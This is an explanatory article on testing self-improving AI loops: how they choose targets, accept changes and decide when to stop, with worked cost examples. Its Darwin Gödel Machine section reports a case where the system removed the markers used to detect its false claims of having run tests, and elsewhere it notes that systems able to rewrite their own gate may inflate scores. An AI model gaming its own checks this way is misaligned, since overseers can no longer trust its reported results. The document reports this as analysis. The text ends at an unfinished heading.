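# Testing whether self-improving AI chooses useful goals and stops when improvement no longer pays

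## How a self-improvement loop works and where it chooses and stops

A self-improving AI system changes parts of itself, tests each change, and keeps the changes that pass. Most current examples are agents, which are language models that use tools, such as a code editor, in a loop until some stopping condition holds. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good's 1966 argument that machines able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work from 1987 on systems that generate and evaluate modified versions of themselves. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. In the core of their sample, the number of papers rose from fewer than ten a quarter in early 2024 to about 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

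A self-improvement loop is a cycle of proposing a change, testing it, and keeping or rejecting it. Each pass is a round. Someone or something has to decide what each round works on and when to stop, and either decision can be wrong even while the loop's scores rise. The loop may improve a skill that nobody needs, or run for weeks after the useful gains have ended.

### One round, step by step

Suppose a coding agent repairs bugs in software projects. Its underlying model never changes, but it starts every job by reading a page of instructions, which it may edit between jobs.

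The page now in use is called the incumbent. The agent uses it to attempt 100 practice bugs and logs each attempt. The improver, the part of the system that proposes changes, then reads the logs. Here it is the same model with a different prompt. It finds two weaknesses in the logs. In nine failures, the agent edited the right file but never ran the project's tests, and in fifteen it got lost in a large codebase. The improver chooses to address the skipped tests, which look easier to fix. It writes a new version of the page, called the candidate, with an added paragraph telling the agent to run the tests before submitting.

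The gate then decides whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. The agent attempts a second set of 100 bugs twice, once with each page. It solves 62 with the incumbent and 65 with the candidate. With the candidate, it solves seven bugs that it failed with the incumbent, but fails four that it had solved, because running the tests pushed some jobs past their time limit. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) gives a notation for this. Each task scores +1 if only the candidate solves it, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 otherwise. The average over tasks is the measured gain, here (7 − 4)/100 = 0.03. A greedy gate accepts any average above zero, so the candidate becomes the incumbent and the next round starts from it.

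A budget limits the loop to, say, 40 rounds or $2,000, whichever is reached first. The tester uses a third set of bugs, the held-out tasks, to compare the current version with the untouched starting version, called the no-update baseline. Neither the improver nor the gate ever uses these tasks. The separate set is necessary because, after thirty rounds of keeping whatever scores best on the gate's same 100 bugs, part of the apparent gain is likely to be luck and part a close fit to those particular bugs. Papers in this field sometimes call the gate's tasks "held-out" because the improver did not learn from them directly, but they can't serve as the tester's held-out tasks once they have been used to choose among candidates.

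### What the loop can change

A self-improving agent can change more than its instructions. Ren and colleagues describe an agent as the weights of its model plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Many papers call the scaffold a harness. Ren and colleagues count a change as self-improvement only if it lasts, so notes that the agent keeps while it works on one bug and then discards do not qualify. Chen and colleagues use a broader definition, which includes a system that revises its own answer. They order changes by how long they last. A revised answer disappears with the episode, weight changes made during use last for a session, and changes to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely.

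A mistake is more serious when the loop trains new weights than when it edits a prompt. A tester can restore the previous prompt in seconds, whereas training takes longer, costs more, and affects the model's behaviour more broadly. The same expected gain may therefore justify another round of prompt editing but not another round of training.

A self-improving system can also change how it makes improvements. For example, the bug-fixing agent might be allowed to rewrite the prompt under which it reads its logs and proposes changes. One edit to that prompt could make every later proposal better or worse. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) puts two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in this class because both make the modification procedure editable. This makes it harder to decide when to stop, because past gains are a weaker guide to future gains once the procedure that produced them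 has changed. A worse problem arises if the system can also rewrite its own gate, because a higher score may then mean only that the test became easier. Chen and colleagues' main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, which works against a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended self-improvement, which can also change the criteria.

### Choosing, accepting and ending

The worked example contains three decisions. The first, goal selection, was to choose the skipped tests over the large codebases. The second, made at the gate, was to accept the page that solved 65 bugs. The third, covered by the stopping rule, is whether to run another round. People may hand over one of these decisions and keep the others, which is one reason autonomy comes in degrees.

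All three decisions use the same scores, so they are easy to confuse. When a candidate reaches the gate, it has already been built and paid for, so any real gain is worth keeping. Another round costs more money, and its result is not yet known. Yin and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for ending the loop, called the worthwhile gain, which is the smallest expected improvement that justifies another round. In most of their experiments it is one percentage point. For example, if the agent finds a page in round 20 that solves one more bug, the gate should accept it, but round 21 may still not be worth running.

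The opposite mistake is to treat a run of rejections as a plateau, which is a stretch of rounds in which expected gains stay below the worthwhile gain. After five rejections in a row, the incumbent's score is flat whether the candidates fell far short or narrowly missed. Yin and colleagues therefore track the results of every candidate, including the rejected ones, instead of the incumbent's score.

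Even a true plateau on one measure need not end the loop. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), which describes a loop for improving a model after its initial training, distinguishes two explanations for a stall. Either the capability is exhausted, or the measure no longer gives useful information about it. In the second case, the loop switches to a different measure but keeps scoring every version against the original target, a fixed anchor, so that switching measures cannot be mistaken for improvement. The bug-fixing agent might be stuck on skipped tests but still have a great deal to learn about large codebases. A stopping rule that ignores this possibility will end the loop too early, though a loop that responds to every stall with a new target may never end.

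The acceptance step can also go wrong, because a change may score better by chance. *PACE* (2026) observes that self-evolving agents now commit changes on "unguarded point estimates", meaning a single measured score with no allowance for noise. In the invented example, if the new paragraph made no difference and each of the eleven changed results were a coin toss, seven or more would still favour the candidate about 27% of the time.

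### Three kinds of stop

Stopping can mean three things. An agent may finish a task, such as submitting a repair before turning to the next bug, but this has no bearing on whether its instructions need more work. The system may end the loop by its own decision, which here means only that its own output, and not a limit set by others, ends the rounds. Or the loop may stop for an outside reason, because the budget runs out, a time limit expires or a person intervenes.

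A log can look the same whether a model chose to stop, ran out of budget or was stopped by an external detector, because in each case the entries end. A system that stops at round 40 of a 40-round budget has given no evidence of judgement, and neither has a model whose loop ends because people attached a statistical detector to it. Yin and colleagues built a detector of this kind, which requires no change to the underlying system. Its success is evidence about the detector, not about whether the model would have stopped unaided.

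Stopping unaided doesn't prove good judgement either. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which a team from Princeton, Stanford and several other institutions gave AI agents six days and a $3,000 budget each to answer an open research question. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, and neither of the two main runs used half of its budget. The researchers whose questions the agents had worked on reviewed both papers and rejected them. These were stops of the first kind, where the agent considers its task finished, but they show that a bad stop can be hard to separate from a bad choice. The agents had persisted with unpromising directions through many revisions, and seven more hours on the same hypothesis would probably have achieved little, though the unspent money might have been useful for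 testing a different one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best early worked example, a coding system built at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the newer system relies on benchmark tests.

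The search began with one simple agent with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed, and only the code around it could change. The search kept an archive of agents. In each round it drew a parent from the archive, gave the parent one improvement to make to its own code, and tested the resulting child. It added the child to the archive if the child ran and could still edit code, even if it did not outperform its parent.

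The draw favoured agents that scored well and had few working children. Each agent's weight was 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) multiplied by 1/(1 + n), where a was its score and n was its number of working children. An agent that solved half its tasks and had no working children had a weight of 0.5. With four working children, its weight fell to 0.1, still about twice that of an agent that solved 20% of its tasks and had none. Every agent with less than a perfect score had some chance of being selected.

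After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In the line of descent that led to this agent, the children at rounds 4 and 56 scored below their parents, so a rule that rejected any drop in score would have discarded them. When Zhang and colleagues always branched from the top scorer, the search reached only 39.7%. When they dropped the archive and built on the latest version alone, it reached 23.0%. These results are fairly strong evidence against stopping after one disappointing round, although they report repeated runs only for a second, cheaper benchmark.

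The second benchmark, Polyglot, sets programming tasks in several languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agent from each benchmark on the other, whose tasks had not guided its search. The SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, and the Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0%. The improvement therefore carried over to new tasks, although part of it was specific to the tasks used to select the agents.

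The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 a round. A comparison run, in which the original agent made all the modifications and never benefited from them, reached 39.0% for about $10,000. The first 19 points therefore cost roughly $530 each, and the 11 more that self-improvement added cost about $1,100 each. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is preferable even at a higher price. They may be right, but they did not put a value on a point, so we can't tell whether the extra $12,000 was well spent.

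The researchers chose coding as the goal and wrote the formula for drawing parents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the logs of failed attempts and picked the next improvement, following a prompt that asked for a single high-impact change. A fixed rule admitted children to the archive, and the run ended when a counter reached 80. The agent under improvement did the rewriting but made none of these decisions. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains, and they do not show that a shorter one would have been enough.

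A related experiment showed early on how the gate can fail. It aimed to reduce hallucination, in this case an agent's false claims that it had run tests. According to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Darwin-Gödel Machine evolves by rewriting its own code*, the system in some cases removed the markers used to detect these claims. This lowered the measured amount of hallucination without fixing the actual problem.

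### Fixed budgets and human goals

Yin and colleagues report that self-evolving systems typically run for a preset number of rounds or until they use up a preset amount of computing, even if the later rounds achieve nothing. One of their runs, on the question-answering benchmark SearchQA, had a budget of 40 rounds. Their detector stopped the loop at round 4 and returned an earlier version that scored 82.43% on unseen questions, against 82.00% for the full run, with 91.6% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes). This was their most favourable case, and the smallest saving across their three main benchmarks was 48.4%.

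There is still a good argument for capping the number of rounds as a backstop, although the cap doesn't help decide where below it the loop should stop. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in a fully general setting where proposals can adapt to the gate, no gate that always finishes can guarantee both that it never accepts a false improvement and that it never misses a real one. The guarantee becomes possible again when each evaluation has a time limit and the number of candidates is finite, but it then applies only to the bounded score that the gate measures.

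People still set the goals of AI research to a greater extent than they do the work. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, published in October by the research institute RAND, that AI generates most new code at several leading laboratories, yet "no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors". This covers only disclosed systems, and the paper also finds that laboratories do not report systematically on how far they have automated their research. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave a partial estimate. It found that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in earlier years, and that greater use of AI in research and development could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens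 if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). The estimate concerns the speed of the work and does not show who chose it.

Chen and colleagues likewise find that the need to set the direction of research keeps people in the loop. They attribute part of the difficulty to verification, which better evaluators can ease, and the rest to choosing what is worth evaluating, which better evaluators do not solve. A rising benchmark score does not show whether that choice was right, because someone picked the benchmark before the first round began. Anyone testing a loop that chooses its own targets and decides when to stop therefore has to check separately whether it worked on the right thing and stopped at the right time.

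## Working out when another round is worth its cost

A self-improvement loop should run another round as long as the expected value of continuing exceeds the cost of the round plus its expected harm. All three must be measured in the same unit, and the choice of unit can change the answer as much as any of the estimates.

### The terms of the comparison

The expected value of continuing includes the next round's expected gain, which is how much better, on average, the version in use will be after the round than it is now. A reliable gate keeps this gain from falling below zero. With such a gate, a round with a one-in-five chance of a ten-point improvement, and no improvement otherwise, has an expected gain of two points. The value of continuing also includes what later rounds would add, minus their costs. People easily forget these later gains, and leaving them out can end a loop too soon.

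The cost of another round is everything spent before the next chance to stop, including computing, test tasks, staff time and delay. Money spent on earlier rounds doesn't count, because stopping won't bring it back.

Expected harm is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. For this decision, only the harm that another round would add matters. Continuing to use a flawed version also carries risk, so a round that repairs a dangerous fault may reduce expected harm overall.

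An exchange rate converts these quantities into one unit. Suppose each round of the bug-fixing agent's loop now trains new weights instead of editing a page of instructions, and costs $1,500. The team expects to give the agent 5,000 more bugs before replacing it, and each extra repair saves $20 of an engineer's time. Raising the repair rate by one percentage point is then worth 50 repairs, or $1,000, so a round must gain 1.5 points to break even. If the team expected 50,000 bugs instead, a gain of 0.15 points would cover the same cost. The right stopping point therefore depends on how much the team will use the improved system, which a benchmark score does not show.

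### Six rounds, worked through

Suppose the six rounds available to this team have expected gains of 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 units. The table gives the net total if the loop stops after each round, first with the running cost alone and then with an expected harm of 2 units a round.

| Stop after round | Expected gain of that round | Net total, cost 1.5 a round | Net total, cost 1.5 plus harm 2 a round |
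|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 8 | −2 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 6.75 | −5.25 |

Without the harm, the loop should run three rounds, for a net gain of 9.5 units. Running all six rounds produces the best agent, with a total gain of 15.75 units compared with 14 after three, but the net gain is only 6.75. A tester who compared only final scores would prefer the six-round run.

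Optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to end a process for the best average result, usually solves such problems by working backwards. After round 5, another round would gain 0.25 at a cost of 1.5, so the loop should stop, and continuing is worth nothing. The same holds after rounds 4 and 3. After round 2, continuing is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. After round 1, it is worth 4 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 3. At the start, it is worth 8 − 1.5 + 3 = 9.5, which matches the table.

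In the harm column, each round is assumed to have a 0.5% chance of a 400-unit loss, for example because a retrained agent deletes a customer's data. The expected loss is 0.005 × 400 = 2 units per round, which is more than the computing cost, and the loop should now stop after two rounds. The third round is no longer worthwhile once the chance of the loss exceeds 0.125%, and the second once it exceeds 0.625%. Stopping after two rounds is therefore right for any probability between those figures, so the team doesn't need an exact one. It does need evidence from outside the loop, because at 0.5% a round, six rounds would pass without incident 97% of the time. Averaging isn't acceptable for every kind of harm, a problem covered in the later section on serious risks.

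### When looking one round ahead is enough

Working backwards requires a forecast for every future round, which few teams have. A common shortcut is to compare stopping now with running one more round and then stopping. Thomas Ferguson's textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls this the one-stage look-ahead rule and proves that it is optimal when the number of rounds is limited and the problem is monotone. A problem is monotone if, once stopping is the better choice under this rule, it remains so at every later round, whatever the results in between. The six-round example is monotone because its gains only fall and its price per round stays the same.

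The chapter also gives a small example in which the shortcut fails. Stopping immediately yields 1, stopping after one step yields 0, and stopping after two steps yields 2. Someone who looks only one step ahead stops immediately and gets 1 instead of 2. Something similar could happen to the bug-fixing agent if its three rounds offered gains of 8, 1 and 6 at a cost of 1.5 each. Perhaps the second round builds a tool for searching large codebases, which helps little until the third round trains the agent to use it. Under the shortcut, the loop would end after round 1 with a net gain of 6.5, although three rounds would net 10.5.

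The one-round comparison can err only by stopping too early. If running one more round and then stopping beats stopping now, continuing is the right choice. A tester can therefore fault a system that stops while the comparison favours continuing. If a system continues when the comparison favours stopping, the tester should ask for its reason before faulting it, because the gain that justifies continuing may not come until the second round.

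Ferguson's chapter suggests using the one-round comparison until it favours stopping, then checking two rounds ahead, then three. This can still miss a better plan. In one of the chapter's statistical examples, looking one or two observations ahead favours stopping immediately, but it is better to take one observation and then, if the result warrants it, continue to the forty-first. The equivalent for a loop is a single pilot round with the option of a long run afterwards.

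### The value of a computation

Artificial intelligence researchers met the same problem in deciding when a program should stop computing and act. A chess program can always search further, but searching uses up the time on its clock. Their answer was to value a computation by the improvement it is likely to bring to the final decision, minus the cost of the time it takes. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces this idea to work that Matheson and I. J. Good published independently in 1968, and to the theory that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed from the late 1980s. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999) summarises Russell and Wefald's ideal procedure as doing the computation with the highest value until every remaining value is negative, and then acting. *Learning to select computations* (2017) specifies that the value should assume the program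 continues optimally afterwards, and should subtract the cost of those later computations too.

In a self-improvement loop, the final decision is which version to use, and a computation can be a whole round or a single test. A test that could not change that decision has no value, however informative it is. If the current version is so far ahead that no plausible result on another hundred bugs would favour the candidate, testing on those bugs wastes money.

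Hay and colleagues maximise the expected value of the option finally chosen, minus c × N, where c is the cost of one computation and N is the number performed. They prove that, under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. Because the program could stop at once at no cost, the best policy's average computation cost can't exceed its average gain, which can't exceed the value of perfect information. A similar limit applies to the loop. If at most 15.75 units of improvement are available and each round costs 1.5 units, no sensible policy runs more than 10.5 rounds on average. This limit rules out a plan for forty rounds without a forecast of what each round would gain.

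The limit applies to the average, and a single run may exceed it. Hay and colleagues give a case where the best policy keeps testing an uncertain option while its successes and failures stay nearly equal. Such a run can last arbitrarily long, though long runs are exponentially rare. One long run is therefore weak evidence that a policy stops too late, and a tester needs many runs to judge it.

Estimating the value of a computation also takes resources. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the perfect sequence of computations is intractable, and that trying to find it can be worse than not trying, because a good reasoner may reach the same answer with less effort. Some estimation is usually better than either none or a search for the perfect sequence. If a $500 pilot could reveal that a $1,500 round would achieve nothing, running the pilot saves money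 on average only if it prevents such a round more than a third of the time.

Some evidence suggests that crude estimates can work. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call the assumption that only one more step will follow "untenable in general". Their Othello program relied on it anyway and soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) adopts the same assumption for planning problems and acknowledges that it overlooks later improvements. But a game program makes many small decisions about what to examine, each of which takes little compute, so one premature stop does little harm. A premature stop matters more in a self-improvement loop, which may have only a few dozen expensive rounds, because it ends the loop.

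### Choosing a challenge and stopping with one rule

The comparison so far assumes someone has already decided what the next round will work on. A system that sets its own goals must also make that choice. One common approach uses bandit algorithms, which divide trials among options with uncertain rewards. Hay and colleagues point out that these algorithms assume an endless sequence of trials and include no decision to stop.

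In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman published a rule that settles which option to try next and when to stop. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes his setting as a row of closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown value. The searcher knows the odds for each box and the cost of opening it. The searcher may open boxes in any order, stop at any time, and keep one prize from the opened boxes. In a self-improvement loop, a box is a challenge, the cost of opening it is the cost of working on that challenge, and the prize is the resulting improvement.

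For each challenge, the rule requires a single number, the reservation value z, which solves

E[max(X − z, 0)] = cost,

where X is the uncertain prize and E stands for the average over its possible values. The number has a plain meaning. Someone who already holds a prize worth z would break even by trying this challenge, since the average improvement on z exactly covers the cost. The searcher tries challenges in descending order of z, and stops when the best prize in hand is worth more than the z of every challenge left.

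Suppose challenge A costs 1 and yields 10 with probability 0.2, while challenge B costs 1 and yields 4 with probability 0.9, and each yields nothing otherwise. For A, 0.2 × (10 − z) = 1, so z is 5. For B, 0.9 × (4 − z) = 1, so z is about 2.89. The rule puts A first because its z is higher, even though A's expected profit on its own is 1, compared with 2.6 for B.

- Trying A first costs 1. With probability 0.2 it pays 10, which exceeds B's 2.89, so the search stops. Otherwise the search moves to B, which has an expected profit of 2.6. The average is −1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 3.08.
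- Trying B first costs 1. Even if B pays 4, A is still worth trying, because its z of 5 is higher, and the position is then worth 4.2 on average. If B pays nothing, trying A is worth 1. The average is −1 + 0.9 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.88.

Both orders end with the same prizes. The difference of 0.2 arises because starting with A avoids paying for B one time in five. A tester who expected the system to begin with the most profitable challenge would wrongly mark starting with A as a mistake.

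In Weitzman's own example, one box costs 15 to open and contains 55 or 100 with equal probability. The other costs 20 and contains 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The first box has a higher average, a lower cost and less risk, but its reservation value is 70, compared with 140 for the second. Opening the second box first yields an average of 78 after costs, while the other order yields 75.

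Beyhaghi and Cai also describe a 2016 proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that gives testers a benchmark. The benchmark is the average value of the largest prize after each prize is capped at its box's reservation value. No policy can score higher on average, and Weitzman's rule achieves this score. For challenges A and B, the capped prizes are 5 and 2.89, and the average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 2.89 = 3.08. A system that always started with B and then continued correctly would score 2.88, or about 94% of the maximum.

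### Where Weitzman's rule fails

The rule suits a choice between alternative solutions to the same weakness. If the bug-fixing agent could get better at large codebases through a new prompt, a new search tool or more training, and would keep only the best of these, its problem would be much like Weitzman's. Many self-improvement loops differ from this in important ways.

Gains may add up. If A improves the agent's testing and B improves its navigation, the agent can keep both gains, so success with A is no reason to skip B. Trying both yields 2 + 3.6 − 2 = 3.6 on average, whereas Weitzman's rule would stop after a success with A and average only 3.08. When gains add up and do not affect each other, the better rule is to try every challenge whose expected gain exceeds its cost, in any order. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) examines intermediate cases to find which payoffs, beyond the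 single best prize, still allow a simple rule like Weitzman's.

One challenge may also unlock another. Suppose challenge C costs 1 and pays nothing itself, but the agent must complete it before attempting D, which costs 1 and pays 20 with probability 0.5. C is never worth trying on its own, but C and D together cost 2 for an even chance of 20, which gives C an adjusted reservation value of 16, far above A's 5. Boodaghians, Fusco and colleagues (2020) show in *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* that choosing the highest adjusted value is still optimal when the constraints form a tree, so that each challenge has at most one prerequisite. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, even guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best result is NP-hard if several different challenges can unlock the same one, or if the searcher may keep several prizes. An efficient method is therefore unlikely to exist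 in those cases.

Results on different challenges are often related. If one new prompt fails to help with large codebases, a second will probably fail too, but Weitzman's rule treats the two results as independent. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Gergatsouli and Tzamos, 2023) adapts the rule by recalculating every reservation value after each result. When the aim is to minimise total cost, the adapted rule comes within a constant factor of the best fixed order. Beyhaghi and Cai report that no efficient method can guarantee this when the aim is to maximise gains. Recalculating after each round is still sensible here, but it has no such guarantee.

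Weitzman's model also assumes that the searcher must open a box before taking the prize, which isn't true of a loop that can adopt a candidate without testing it. Hay and colleagues show that there may then be no fixed ranking of which option to inspect first. In their example, one option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and inspecting either costs 0.2. The searcher should inspect the riskier option first if the fallback is poor, but the safer one first if the fallback is worth about 1. Requiring a test of every candidate before adoption therefore also makes the system's choices easier to check.

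### Acting only on proof

Weitzman's searcher knows the odds, but a real loop has to estimate them. The Gödel machine, the theoretical design that the Darwin Gödel Machine is named after, replaces the estimate with a proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run side by side. One part acts in the world using whatever method its designers supplied. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's own code, the resources each operation uses and the goal. The machine switches to new code when this second part finds a proof that switching now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program unchanged.

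A Gödel machine that leaves its program unchanged keeps searching, so its proof must show that rewriting now is better than waiting for any alternative the search might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the stated goal. An ordinary gate only checks whether the candidate beats the incumbent. The Gödel machine makes the full comparison that the one-round shortcut truncates, and it accounts for the time the search takes.

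The same test can end self-improvement. If the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may prove that it should delete its own proof searcher, or it may just shift time from searching to acting. In Schmidhuber's example, it is 8:00 p.m., an agent's fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that setting off now is better than staying hungry.

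Such proofs are rarely available for real systems. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine must ignore some good rewrites even with unlimited computing power. In practice, a lack of suitable axioms prevents proofs long before this limit does. Nobody has axioms that imply how many of next year's bugs a coding agent will fix after another round of training. Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can include probability theory and that the proof can concern expected utility. This allows the claim to be stated formally, but it does not supply true premises about next year's bugs, and a valid proof based on a wrong forecast can still reach a false conclusion.

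The Darwin Gödel Machine made its large gains through testing alone, so his suggestion that people can't do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists is too pessimistic. Proof works best for a narrow class of changes, such as making a subroutine twice as fast without altering its output.

### Why later rounds tend to cost more

The six-round example assumed that every round cost the same, but costs often rise as a system approaches the limit of what it can do. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, March 2026) gives two reasons that concern human supervision. Expert-labelled data is expensive, and the cost of each additional piece grows rapidly while the supply of experts stays limited. Once a model approaches human ability in a field, human feedback may also no longer contain enough information to improve it.

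Yang and colleagues present this as a reason for models to generate and judge their own training data, but the costs of that approach also rise. Even if a model learns only from its successful attempts, the failed ones still cost money. At $0.10 per attempt, each success costs $0.20 when half of attempts succeed and $10 when one in a hundred does. Smaller gains also take more test tasks to detect (see the section on noisy scores).

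When each round costs more than the last, the next round's gain should be compared with that round's own cost, because the average cost so far is too low. Suppose the gains are again 8, 4 and 2, but the first round costs 1.5 and each later round costs 50% more than the one before, so the next two cost 2.25 and about 3.4. The third round would lose about 1.4 units, even though its gain of 2 exceeds the average cost of the first two rounds, which is just under 1.9. The Darwin Gödel Machine's later points cost about twice as much each as its earlier ones, so a budget based on the early cost would have been much too low.

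Later rounds can also need fewer resources. Yang and colleagues describe Craw4LLM, a method for choosing which web pages to collect for training, which achieved more than 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while collecting 21% of the pages. If a loop could discover a similar method, its later rounds might use fewer resources, and looking only one round ahead might end the loop too early. Looking one round ahead is enough if expected gains never rise and the resources needed per round never fall.

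### When nobody can price the benefit

The team in the example knew what a repaired bug was worth, but nobody can say with much confidence what another point of reasoning ability is worth in a general model. The calculation might therefore seem impossible.

A rough range for the value of a point is often enough to decide when to stop. At $1,500 a round, a third round that adds two points is worthwhile if a point is worth more than $750, and a fourth that adds one point is worthwhile only if a point is worth more than $1,500. Three rounds is therefore the right number for any value between those figures. A sixth round that adds a quarter of a point is worthwhile only if a point is worth more than $6,000. A team that commits to six rounds in advance is implicitly accepting that price. Asking whether the team would pay $6,000 for one more point is easier than asking what a point is worth.

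Schmidhuber notes that a proof only has to show which of two utilities is higher, without calculating either. For example, if a change halves the running time of a heavily used routine and takes negligible resources to make, the exact value of the time saved doesn't matter.

The objection has more force when a round brings benefits and losses of different kinds. A round might raise the repair rate by two points but make the agent's code harder for engineers to read, and people may reasonably disagree about whether that trade is worthwhile. The team can repeat the calculation with each exchange rate between the two that someone is prepared to defend. The disagreement affects the decision only if some of these rates favor stopping and others favor continuing. In that case, the people responsible have to choose the rate rather than leave it to the system, because a system that can decide how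 much a point is worth can justify any number of rounds.

The system may also ignore costs that fall on other people. Economists study a similar problem called delegated search, in which one party hands a search to another with different interests. Beyhaghi and Cai report that the loss from delegating has a limit in a simple case, where each option is either usable or not, but that no constant limit holds more generally. Dividing the search costs between the two parties restores a limit under some conditions. This doesn't transfer directly to an AI system, which has no money of its own to lose, but it suggests subtracting the cost of each round, at a rate set by people, from the score the system is trying to maximise.

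## Testing whether a system chooses useful next challenges

A challenge is worth choosing if working on it would improve the system's real performance more than working on the alternatives would, after accounting for the resources each uses. A real system doesn't have the known odds that Weitzman's rule requires, so it relies on something it can measure, such as how fast it is improving at a skill or how often it solves a kind of task. These measures fail in different ways, so a tester should find out which one a system uses before looking for bad choices.

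### Learning progress

Learning progress is the recent rate of improvement at a skill. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a curious program for improvements in its predictions, not for surprises. A program rewarded for surprise can get stuck watching television static, but one rewarded for improvement moves on because its predictions of static never get better. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later used the idea to guide robots. Their robot sorted its possible activities into groups, tracked how fast its prediction errors fell in each, and usually chose the group where they fell fastest.

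Suppose the bug-fixing agent compares its repair rate on the last 50 bugs of each kind with its rate on the 50 before. The rate rises from 20% to 32% for bugs in large codebases, but stays at 96% for one-line fixes, 50% for bugs that come and go at random, and 0% for bugs in hardware the agent can't reach. An agent that chooses tasks by learning progress would therefore work on large codebases, while one that chooses tasks it solves about half the time would work on the random bugs, where practice doesn't help.

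Learning progress is noisy, however. With 50 bugs in each group, the standard error of that 12-point rise is about nine points, so it could easily be luck. The measure also reflects only past improvement, so a skill that the agent has never practised shows no progress, and neither does one that needs ten rounds of groundwork before the repair rate rises. A system guided by learning progress alone will rarely start on either, so systems that use this measure usually make some choices at random.

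### Rewards for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard

Difficulty is cheaper to measure than progress. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used it to train a language model that invents its own programming puzzles and solves them. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the correct output. The computer rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs. As solver, the model sees part of the puzzle and must supply the missing output, input or program. Training rewards it for correct solutions and also for well-chosen puzzles. The proposer's reward is

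r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise,

where s is the share of several attempts that the solver gets right. A puzzle that the solver always or never solves therefore earns nothing.

Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward and intend it to capture the expected improvement from training on the puzzle. The formula measures current difficulty, so using it as a learnability reward assumes that improvement will follow. It also favours harder puzzles than their phrase "moderate difficulty" suggests. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved once earns 0.875, while a puzzle solved four times earns 0.5. If the solver's true success rate is p and it makes n attempts, the average reward is 1 − p − (1 − p)ⁿ. This peaks at a success rate of about 26% for eight attempts and about 6% for 64. Raising the number of attempts to get a more precise estimate would therefore also push the proposer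 towards much harder puzzles.

The shape of the reward may not matter much. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, replaced it with 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. Validation accuracy fell by 2%, although another system, R-Zero, had used this reward successfully. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and not the proposer, the average score on coding and mathematics fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The proposer is normally shown earlier puzzles and told to write something different. When those puzzles were removed, the score fell more, to 43.8. In this system, a varied supply of puzzles seems to have helped more than learning which puzzles to propose.

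Chae and colleagues also found a possible limit to the gains. The trained model beat its starting model when each had a few attempts at a problem. With many attempts, the starting model did slightly better, but that difference was not statistically significant. Training most likely made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach occasionally, without adding new ones. The study covered one system and two small models, so larger models may behave differently. A tester can check for the same limit by measuring success with one attempt and with many.

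### How RSIAgent decides what to practise

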